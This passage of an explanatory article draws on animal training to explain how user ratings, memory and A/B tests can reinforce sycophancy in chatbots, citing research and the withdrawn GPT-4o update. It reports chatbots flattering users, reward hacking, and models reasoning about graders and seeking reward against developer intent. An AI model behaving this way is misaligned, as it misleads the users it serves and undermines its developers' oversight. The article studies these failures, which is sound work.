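# How everyday user feedback can unintentionally reinforce unwanted AI behavior

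## Reinforcement and how a chatbot is trained

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, and its users react to the answers. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, send a heart, rephrase the question, keep talking or leave. Developers record some of these reactions and use them to train the next version or to decide which version to release. This helps them learn what users value, but it can also strengthen behavior that neither users nor developers want. The best-known case is sycophancy, in which a chatbot trained on approval may come to flatter people and agree with them when they are wrong. Animal trainers have long dealt with a similar problem, because pet owners often teach bad habits by accident when they react to what their animals do. To understand when ordinary reactions have this effect, and how a developer can find and undo it, readers need some behavior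 science and some knowledge of how developers train language models.

### A dog that jumps up

A dog jumps up to greet its owner, who says "off" and pushes it down, but the dog jumps again. According to *The Use of Punishment for Behavior Modification in Animals*, a 2007 statement by the American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior, dogs jump on people to get attention, and owners usually give it to them by talking, yelling, pushing or touching. The American Kennel Club adds that many dogs treat a push as part of a wrestling game. The owner is trying to discourage the jumping but rewards it with the attention the dog wanted.

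Behavior scientists call a consequence reinforcement if it makes the behavior it follows more frequent, whatever anyone intended. In his 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner preferred the word to "reward" because he thought people were less likely to misunderstand it. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* (2009) defines a reinforcer by the change in behavior that follows it, so identifying one requires measuring whether the behavior becomes more frequent.

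In *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019) counted jumps by five dogs whose owners had complained of jumping. In one type of three-minute session, the owner ignored the dog until it jumped, then responded as usual for ten seconds, for example by telling the dog to stay down while gently touching it. One dog jumped an average of 4.8 times in these sessions, compared with 2.6 times in play sessions. The other four jumped mainly to get an object the owner was holding, though one of them also jumped often for attention. Five dogs is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that attention explains every case.

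When the push does increase jumping, it is inadvertent reinforcement, because the owner strengthened the behavior without meaning to. Even AVSAB's statement is inconsistent about this. It first defines reinforcement and punishment by their effects, but a later passage on anti-bark devices classifies techniques by their main goal. Classified by goal, the push would be punishment even if the dog jumps more, because the owner wants the jumping to stop. We can discover that an owner has been teaching the wrong thing only if we define the terms by effect.

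How strongly the push reinforces jumping depends on the contingency, which is how much more likely the consequence is when the behavior occurs than when it doesn't. Suppose the owner reacts nine times in ten when the dog jumps, but only one time in ten when it stands quietly. The contingency is 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8, so jumping is by far the better way to get a reaction. If the owner also reacted nine times in ten when the dog stood quietly, the contingency would be zero and jumping would get the dog no extra attention. An owner who is usually busy can therefore create a strong contingency while giving the dog very little attention overall.

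The behavior can also change in form. An owner who gets used to small hops may stop responding to them and react only to higher jumps. The dog then typically jumps higher, the owner gets used to that too, and the process repeats. This is shaping, a gradual change that comes from reinforcing successive small variations in one direction. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word to Skinner's article. Skinner taught readers to shape a dog's behavior on purpose by picking a line on the far wall, reinforcing the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then choosing a slightly higher line. He also described a mother shaping her child's behavior by accident. She is busy and answers only when the child raises its voice, so the child's usual volume goes up. She gets used to the new level and again answers only the louder calls.

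If attention maintains the jumping, the jumping should decline when the owner withholds attention, a process called extinction. (AVSAB classes withholding attention as "negative punishment", but "extinction" is clearer when what is withheld is what kept the behavior going.) Landsberg, in *Behavior Modification in Dogs*, a guide for pet owners, warns that the behavior often gets worse first, because the dog tries harder for a reward it used to get. An owner who gives in at that point reinforces the hardest jumping so far. Landsberg also notes that occasional petting is enough to keep the habit going. Trainers usually combine extinction with reinforcement of an alternative behavior, which is called differential reinforcement. For instance, the owner stands still while the dog jumps and greets it warmly once it sits.

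Punishment, in the behavioral sense, is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent, whether or not it is harsh. Kneeing a dog in the chest when it jumps on someone is punishment if the dog then jumps less, but reinforcement if the dog enjoys the wrestling and jumps more.

### From text to reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to calculate how probable each next word or word fragment is, and it writes by picking one fragment after another. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment better. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions.

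According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers next fine-tune ChatGPT's base model on good example answers, some written by people and some by existing models, so that it learns to respond as an assistant would. Then they apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to requests, the developers' system rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like them. Anthropic describes a comparable mixture for training its Claude models to handle sensitive conversations, combining feedback from real people with data that the company generates from its own idea of Claude's character.

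A model writes far too many responses during training for people to rate them all. Developers therefore often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how a person would rate or react to a response. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem and presses thumbs-up under the reply. The developer stores the request, the reply and the rating, recording a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. From many such records, a reward model learns to estimate the chance that a reply to a given request will get a thumbs-up. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a new request, and the reward model scores them, say 0.9 for one and 0.5 for another. For each reply, the training program calculates how to change the chatbot's weights slightly to make that reply more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if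 the reply scored above the average and in the opposite direction if it scored below, with larger steps for scores further from the average. After many thousands of these steps, the chatbot writes more replies of the kind that earn high scores. The user's thumbs-up doesn't change the model until a developer runs this training.

The predicted thumbs-up is usually one of several rewards, so its influence depends on its weight in the total. (Developers choose this kind of weight, unlike the weights inside the network.) The table uses invented scores for two replies about a weak poem. One reward measures the quality of the reply and the other predicts the thumbs-up.

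| Reply | Quality | Predicted thumbs-up | Total, weighted 90% quality and 10% thumbs-up | Total, weighted 60% quality and 40% thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favors the frank reply under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though the users and their reactions are the same. The switch happens once the thumbs-up carries more than a fifth of the total weight. If the flattering reply wins, the model is scoring well without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI believes that a shift in the balance of its rewards contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew in April 2025.

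### Sycophancy, flattery and ordinary kindness

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Flattery, meaning unearned praise, is one form of it. In everyday English, both words imply a motive. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) include insincerity and personal advantage, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reports that communication researchers treat flattery as excessive and often strategic praise. The definition for chatbots is based on the answers and not on motive, much as the definition of reinforcement doesn't depend on what the dog's owner intended.

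*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for telling sycophancy from good manners. A response must meet three conditions to count as sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a hope or a claim to expertise; the response moves toward that cue; and the move makes the response less accurate or less independent, or leaves out a correction the user needed. Politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement do not meet the third condition on their own. An answer can meet all three without containing a false statement, for example by praising a business plan and leaving out its main risk. So far, the evidence that people can apply the test consistently comes from a 48-item pilot.

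The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, shows the difference with two answers to a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku. The poem is about fast food in a hotel room and does not have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The answer OpenAI rejects begins "I like it!" and only praises the vivid details. The answer it approves is just as friendly and praises the same details, but it also gives the writer ways to improve the poem by suggesting a sensory image and mentioning the missing syllable pattern.

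Some readers will find even the approved answer too kind, since it closes by calling the poem "unique and evocative", and there is no sharp line between kindness and sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes the criteria Anthropic gave to an automatic classifier, including that praise should be proportional to the merit of the ideas, so someone still has to judge the merit. Using those criteria, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, two subjects where merit is especially hard to judge.

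Agreement is easier to check when a question has a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that can do the subtraction but answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been justified. A model that adds "You are brilliant" is also flattering the user, whichever number it gives.

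These behaviors are also separate inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without each behavior, and took the average difference as that behavior's "direction". In the early layers, the directions for justified and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed distinct from both throughout the network. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along one direction, the matching behavior changed a lot and the other two hardly changed.

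A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore not reduce its flattery, and a test for one can miss the other. This result may not apply to all praise, because the praise in those experiments was mostly aimed at the user, whereas *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise from models exaggerates the quality of the user's work. Inflated praise for an essay might be more similar to agreeing with a false claim than "You are brilliant" is.

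Warmth and sycophancy are also harder to separate in training than in a definition. Anthropic took older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and had newer models continue them. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%, although Opus did very well on the company's main sycophancy test. Anthropic thinks the gap reflects a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, found that users could find this excessive, and reduced the pushback in Opus.

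## Deciding what carries over from animals to models

The case for using animal training to understand chatbots is an argument from analogy. Dogs and chatbots both change according to the consequences of what they do, and neither has access to what the trainer intended, so either can learn something the trainer didn't mean to teach. Even if this is right, the unintended behavior may not be flattery, and a dog trainer's remedies may not work on a model.

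### Testing the premises

Ringer (2022) argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that a model doesn't experience consequences. On this view, the training program uses reward to select weights, and the model never receives it. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

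In one reply, a reader defends comparing a model's reward to a dog's biscuit. The biscuit never enters the dog's brain, which changes because the tongue and nose send it a signal. Training similarly changes a single network over and over, whereas breeding selects among many animals. The reader concedes that a dog can remember earlier biscuits and act on the memory, while a network generally has no such memory of earlier training. Either comparison works for finding behaviors that were reinforced by accident, because high scores make a behavior more frequent whether or not the model can be said to receive anything.

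The premise about intention may not fully carry over to models. Two developers who give the same scores to the same replies will train the same model, apart from chance, even if one hopes for accuracy and the other for popularity. But a model has read a lot about AI during pretraining, so it can make guesses about its trainer. OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, reports that several leading models reason during training about what the grader wants, without special prompting.

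The grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, can be wrong, so predicting its scores accurately doesn't reveal what the developer intended. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, producing models that may act against their developers' intentions when they predict that this will earn more reward. A model that predicts the grader well can therefore end up further from what its developers wanted.

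The conclusion follows whenever the rewards fit more than one lesson. Another reader of Ringer's essay imagines a trainer who writes the numbers 1 to 10 on the floor, asks a dog arithmetic questions and gives it a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer. By chance, the answer is always 6, so the dog learns to put its paw on 6. Ringer's own example is a game-playing program that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was on the left, the program still went right. Similarly, if users mostly give a thumbs-up to replies that are both correct and pleasant, a model can't learn from the ratings alone which of the two to aim for.

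### Rewards that people mean as messages

Even a careful teacher may give rewards that teach the wrong lesson. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people online to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying off four garden tiles. After each step, the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

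The researchers compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximizing learner values each step by the feedback it brings plus the best feedback it can collect later, usually with some discount for delay. A signal-reading learner treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. It considers many possible target behaviors and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

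In words, a target becomes more probable if a teacher who wanted it would have been likely to give this feedback.

Suppose an owner gives praise worth 0.5 for each of the three steps toward the house, a treat worth 1 for going in, and nothing for stepping backward. A dog that walks straight home earns 2.5, and the session ends. A dog that paces forward and back earns 0.5 every second step, so after twenty steps it has 5 and is still outside. The signal-reading learner takes the praise to mean "right direction" and goes home. The reward-maximizing learner keeps pacing, unless it discounts later rewards heavily. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle, meaning one that brings the learner back to where it started with more reward than punishment.

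In the first experiment, each participant judged a single step by each of 24 different dogs. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one of the loops the researchers checked. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would like it. The longest loop, which led through two garden tiles and back to the start, still earned an average of 1.20.

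People reduced their rewards as a dog improved, but slowly. In the second set of experiments, they trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After two days of perfect performance, the long loop would still have earned 0.67. In a version with seven perfect days, it would have earned 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, though people were still rewarding the steps along the way.

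The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that actually responded to the feedback. All of them learned to stay on the path, and the signal-reading learners also learned to enter the house. In the first of these experiments, however, participants could not teach the whole task to any of the reward-maximizing learners, which collected praise on the path without going in. Participants did not reduce their praise in response. The algorithms that were better at maximizing reward were generally harder to train. Every learner could still learn the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished stepping backward or into the garden. Replacing the dog with a virtual four-year-old gave broadly similar results.

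Ho and colleagues designed the grid so that sensible praise would create a loop, and their virtual dogs had no reason of their own to go indoors. Real dogs, however, do learn from their owners. The researchers suggest that dogs may read feedback as a message too. They cite evidence that dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to signs that a person means to communicate, such as eye contact. People also seem to read feedback as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the message across.

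Users can also use ratings to communicate with a chatbot. Someone who presses thumbs-up under a half-finished solution may mean "keep going", but the developer's log records a 1, and a reward model trained on the log learns to score half-finished solutions highly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which is that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

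Actual loops are probably less common with chatbots, since a rating of a single reply involves no sequence of steps, but they could appear in long conversations. If a developer counted every "thanks" as a reward, a chatbot could get more rewards by spreading its help over five messages than by solving the problem in one.

### How the training differs

A dog learns from what happens to it, as it happens, so an owner who dislikes jumping can influence whether the dog jumps. A developer usually trains a chatbot later, on the pooled reactions of many people. The delay matters less than it would with a dog, because each rating is stored with its reply. But pooling means that a user can get behavior that other people's feedback reinforced. If 70% of raters prefer a flattering reply and 30% prefer a frank one, a reward model that can't distinguish the two groups will score flattery higher for everyone,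 including those who preferred frankness.

The reward model adds a second difference. An owner has to be present to reward a dog for jumping, but a reward model scores replies that no user has seen. If it has learned from conversations about poems that praise tends to get a thumbs-up, it may also score praise highly in replies about business plans or symptoms. Both the reward model and the chatbot generalize, and either can do so wrongly, whereas in dog training only the dog generalizes.

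Training a model involves nothing like hunger. A dog that has just eaten may not work for a treat, but the training program applies the same formula to the thousandth high score as to the first. The updates do shrink if all replies start to score equally well, because the program compares each score with the average. But if a more flattering reply then scores even higher, training will reinforce it.

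A trained model might nonetheless behave as if it were hungry. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares a model that has a preference for high scores to a hungry dog, which obeys while the trainer controls the food but loses interest in the trainer when it finds a spilled stash. The essay proposes guaranteeing such a model a high score unless someone catches it undermining its developers, so that it can focus on the work. This assumes that the model has such a preference, but in the essay's trial of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own.

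Unlike dog owners, developers can also restore an earlier state, by going back to a model's previous weights. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This removes whatever the model learned from the update, but the ratings and reward model may still exist, and training on them again could produce the same behavior. Developers can also train two copies of a model from the same saved weights, changing only the rewards. This makes functional analysis (varying consequences to find which one maintains a behavior) cleaner than it can be with two dogs.

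### Habits the learner brings

Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where their methods failed. In one, they rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a metal box. The raccoon was reluctant to let go of a single coin, and when it had two, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This got worse over time, even though the rubbing earned no food.

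Pigs had a similar problem. They learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward, and at first did so eagerly. After weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins, pushing them along with its snout and tossing them in the air. The Brelands thought a pig might not be hungry enough, but greater hunger made the behavior stronger. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day.

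The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Raccoons instinctively rub and wash food and pigs root for it, and these behaviors gradually replaced the trained ones. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the process was more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that predicts food comes to trigger a response. On this view, the pig roots at the coin because the coin has become a sign of food. The Brelands picked their cases "more or less at random" from many failures, so their paper can't be used to estimate how often drift happens. Some behavior analysts took the paper as a betrayal. In an interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey recalled that Skinner did too, at first.

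The Brelands kept using conditioning but rejected the assumptions that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that trainers can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well. Instinct could also help them, as with their "dancing" chicken, which was only scratching as chickens do when they look for food.

A chatbot also starts reinforcement learning with existing tendencies, which it learned in pretraining. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argues that these still have a substantial influence afterward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models finish training without learning certain ways to cheat for reward because they never tried them. This is plausible because training can only score replies that the model writes. If polite agreement is common in the text a model learned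 from, flattery will be among the first things it tries, and a small reward could strengthen it.

This is an argument, though, not an experiment on flattery. It also has no parallel to the strangest part of the Brelands' findings, that the pigs' rooting grew even as it lost them food. In a chatbot, each update pushes against an old habit that scores below average. The warning against assuming a blank slate does carry over. A chatbot may have been flattering before it was trained on user feedback, so a developer has to compare the model before and after that training before blaming the users.

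### Whether reward becomes a goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward. On this view, a chatbot could learn to flatter users from thumbs-up ratings without wanting those ratings, so the common explanation that a dog jumps because it wants attention may not carry over to the chatbot.

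Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen routines for noticing and grabbing trash. Later, the robot may work out that it could press the button itself, but it has no reason to, because its training hasn't made pressing the button a goal. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", much as Skinner preferred "reinforcement".

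Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing models that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that pursue this above all. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it, such as clearing away trash.

Turner limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model directly toward outputs that scored well. There is a stronger case that a system aims at reward when its training method learns to predict reward and plans with those predictions. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model already has the concept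 of reward, so training could strengthen computations about the grader. The findings from OpenAI and Apollo Research make this plausible.

Mallen and Shlegeris think that reward alone doesn't determine what motivates a model. A model could score well because it wants reward, because it wants something else that a high score helps it get, or because it has a set of narrower habits that happen to score well. Observers may not be able to tell which. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the view that OpenAI's o3 was simply seeking reward during training, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

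User feedback can reinforce flattery whether the model has learned a habit or a goal, but the difference matters in new situations. A chatbot with a habit of praising poems would probably keep praising them whoever was grading, while one that pursued high scores might turn harsh if it believed the grader liked harshness. A developer could try to tell the two apart by describing a harsher grader to the model, but a model that didn't pursue high scores might also turn harsh because it took the description as a request for harsher feedback.

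| Finding about animals or their trainers | Does it transfer to chatbots? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence can strengthen behavior that nobody meant to teach | Directly | Updates depend on scores, whatever the developer intended |
| Varying the consequences can show what maintains a behavior | Directly | Developers can train copies of one model with different rewards |
| People reward progress as a message, and some learners exploit it | As a hypothesis | The experiments used virtual dogs and children, and a rating of one reply forms no loop |
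| Owners who get used to a behavior shape stronger forms of it | As a hypothesis | Users would have to get used to flattery, and developers to keep training on new reactions |
| Existing habits affect what reward can teach | As a hypothesis | Pretraining supplies habits, but their role in flattery needs testing |
| Behavior may get worse when the reward stops | As a weak hypothesis | Nothing in the weight update requires it |
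| Hunger makes food a stronger reward | No | The update formula has no hunger in it |
| Trainers cannot return a learner to its earlier state | No | Developers can restore saved weights |

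## Tracing how user reactions reach a model

The cause of a chatbot's flattery is hard to trace because a user's reaction can influence the chatbot within seconds or after months, and can change it for one person or for everyone. A good first step is to list every route by which reactions could reach the model. The table lists five, and a product may use any combination of them.

| Route | Whose chatbot changes | How soon | How to reverse it | What to find out |
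|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions serve as reward | Everyone's | With the next trained version, typically after weeks or months | Restore earlier weights, and correct or drop the data before training again | Which reactions earn reward, and how much weight they have |
| Reactions select training examples | Everyone's | With the next trained version | Restore earlier weights, and correct or drop the examples | Which reactions get a reply into the training data, and who interprets them |
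| Reactions decide between versions | First the test users', then everyone's | Days or weeks | Bring back the earlier version | Which measures decide, and what can overrule them |
| Memory stores details about the user | One user's | In the next conversation | Edit or delete the memory | What the memory contains, and which instructions come with it |
| The model adapts to the current conversation | One user's | In the next reply | Start a new conversation with memory off | How much of the conversation the model sees |

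Developers can fill in the last column from their own records, but outsiders have to rely on help pages and published research, which will usually leave gaps.

### Reactions as reward

The most direct route is to turn each reaction into a number and train the program to get higher numbers. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported on an early example, a program of the same name that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world. From May to October 2000, Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could, for example, stay silent, introduce two people, quote the *Boston Globe* or start a "roll call", a word game in which people who share a sentiment join in. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted gestures that people in LambdaMOO already used with each other, such as hugging and spanking, but gave them less weight.

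The learning program credited each reaction to the last action Cobot had taken on its own initiative. Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, but those answers were not part of the training. A user who hugged it for a good answer therefore rewarded that earlier action instead.

Cobot learned separate preferences for each user, unlike a chatbot whose developers pool everyone's ratings. It then blended the preferences of the people in the room. One user rewarded roll calls so consistently that Cobot's policy for that user chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. Cobot started more roll calls when this user arrived and returned to a more even mixture of actions when the user left.

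Developers now usually train a reward model on user reactions, then use its scores to train the chatbot. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 17,106 replies that users of a Chinese assistant had liked or disliked, in almost equal numbers. On a balanced test, it predicted the user's reaction correctly 77% of the time. The best general-purpose model scored 75%, and three people with customer-service experience scored between 66% and 74% on smaller samples. The researchers used their reward model to grade chatbots, but a developer could use the same scores as rewards in training.

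According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train its models. Meta has trained models on heart reactions, and the coding tool Cursor runs a live training loop that can produce a new version from users' reactions within hours.

### Reactions that select training examples

Reactions can also determine which replies a model learns from. A developer might keep the replies that users liked and train the model to imitate them, or pair a better reply with a worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

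Few people press feedback buttons, so *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for approval and disapproval in users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, a language model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

For the full dataset, the labeling model sorted the messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers discarded most of the neutral cases and gave the other levels grades from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 graded replies. Positive engagement received a 3, and one example is a user who writes "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"

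The labeling instructions call for positive emotion as well as a follow-up question, but if a message is unclear, the labeling model may instead rate the chatbot's reply, entering a 3 if it is good or a 1 if it is poor. Peng and colleagues then changed 12,310 neutral cases to positive because the user had approved of another reply on a similar subject within two turns. This increased the number of positive examples by 29%.

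These figures imply about 55,000 positive examples, or roughly 30% of the total. In the sample of 10,000, only about 6% of the non-neutral messages were positive. Most of the recorded approval therefore probably comes from the labeling rules, not from anything users clearly expressed.

A small number of labels can also have a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% without them. But the corrections also made it more cautious about harmless requests, for which it preferred a helpful answer 72% of the time, down from 97%.

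Peng and colleagues then used a reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small chatbot model from Meta. Llama wrote eight replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama to favor the best. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. None of the benchmarks tests for sycophancy, so the gain doesn't show whether counting engagement as approval also made the model more flattering.

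### Choosing between versions

A developer can also use reactions to choose which finished version to release, without training on them. In an A/B test, the developer compares ratings, or the share of people who come back, between users of the new version and users of the old one. The reactions don't change the model's weights, but a more flattering version can still win. If each new version is built from the last winner and the more flattering one keeps winning, the chatbot becomes more flattering over time. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update appeared to please the users who tried it in such a test.

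Public voting can have the same effect. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two replies, usually from different models, and vote for the one they prefer. A developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to release whichever version wins more votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded 12,759 of these comparisons for how far each reply agreed with the user. The winning reply agreed more in 28% of cases and less in 20%, with no difference in the rest. The preference is weak, and agreement is often justified, but a developer who kept choosing versions by votes would also be selecting slightly for agreement.

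### Memory

Memory lets a person's past reactions affect their own later conversations. Software saves details from earlier chats and adds them to the model's input when the person asks a new question. If a saved note says that a writer dislikes criticism of her novel, the model may go easier on the next chapter, even though its weights haven't changed.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, covers three failures. The assistant may accept a false statement, endorse an exaggerated version of the user's values, or confirm a "memory" that isn't in its store.

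*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of memory on sycophancy. The researchers had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for about two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a participant's real conversations, and with a memory profile built from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

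| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with real conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

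The changes are regression estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals, but being a man or a liberal made no significant difference. More importantly, the memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than what the model knows about the user. A developer who finds that memory increases sycophancy should therefore test the instruction and the stored details separately.

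Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in a test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement and counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else hardly changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the average is a poor predictor for any one model. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

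### The current conversation

A model also adapts within a conversation, because it generates each reply from text that includes the earlier messages. If a user writes "thanks, that's so kind" or "stop nitpicking", those words can affect the next answer. The effect ends with the conversation unless a memory feature saves something from it.

Long conversations can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on their content. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of personal conversation, inappropriate agreement rose by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points, even if the conversation belonged to a different invented user. The same amount of conversation about math, science and coding lowered it by about 1.5 points.

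Jain and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the participants' real conversations, but its sycophancy rate also rose by 15 points with impersonal conversations about facts and writing tasks, and Gemini's rose by 9. The researchers had to exclude many of Llama's runs because the added text made it produce gibberish, so its result may partly reflect trouble with long inputs.

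Conversations can also influence how a model presents a subject. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain possible government policies and had participants rate how closely the explanations matched their own politics. The ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when a model could work out a participant's views from earlier conversations.

Without added background, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test agreed inappropriately with 34% of single messages whose wording suggested the user was closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those whose wording suggested the user was open to it.

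Neither study establishes that users' reactions caused the changes, because the conversations contained opinions, personal details and requests as well as any thanks or complaints. To show reinforcement within a conversation, researchers would have to vary only the reactions. They could have a simulated user thank the model for flattering replies in one set of conversations and for frank replies in another, and compare how often each kind of reply appears in each set.

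### Who reacts, and how often

Users rarely rate replies. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in about 40,000 sampled sessions, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. They report dislikes as 0.16% of sessions, but a session can contain many replies, so the share of replies that got a dislike must be lower. A frustrated user may also repeat a request several times in one session, so the share of sessions with a repeat may be less than a quarter. The counts leave out likes and cover only users who had agreed to share their data.

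The implicit signals involve some guesswork. Software flagged a repeated or rephrased request when a message closely resembled the previous one, and a language model checked the result. But someone who repeats a request may just want a second version of a poem. The software flagged "skimming" when the user's next message came within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. Hong and colleagues based their rules for implicit feedback on what happened around explicit dislikes, so the rules extrapolate from a small group to most users, who don't press the dislike button.

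Other estimates of how often people react use different denominators. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Peng and colleagues' figure of 1% for positive reactions is a share of follow-up messages, so it excludes users who got a good answer and left.

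Sparse ratings would be less of a problem if they came from a random selection of users. Suppose that 60% of people like a flattering reply and 40% dislike it. If 3% of those who like it press thumbs-up and 1% of those who dislike it press thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings is

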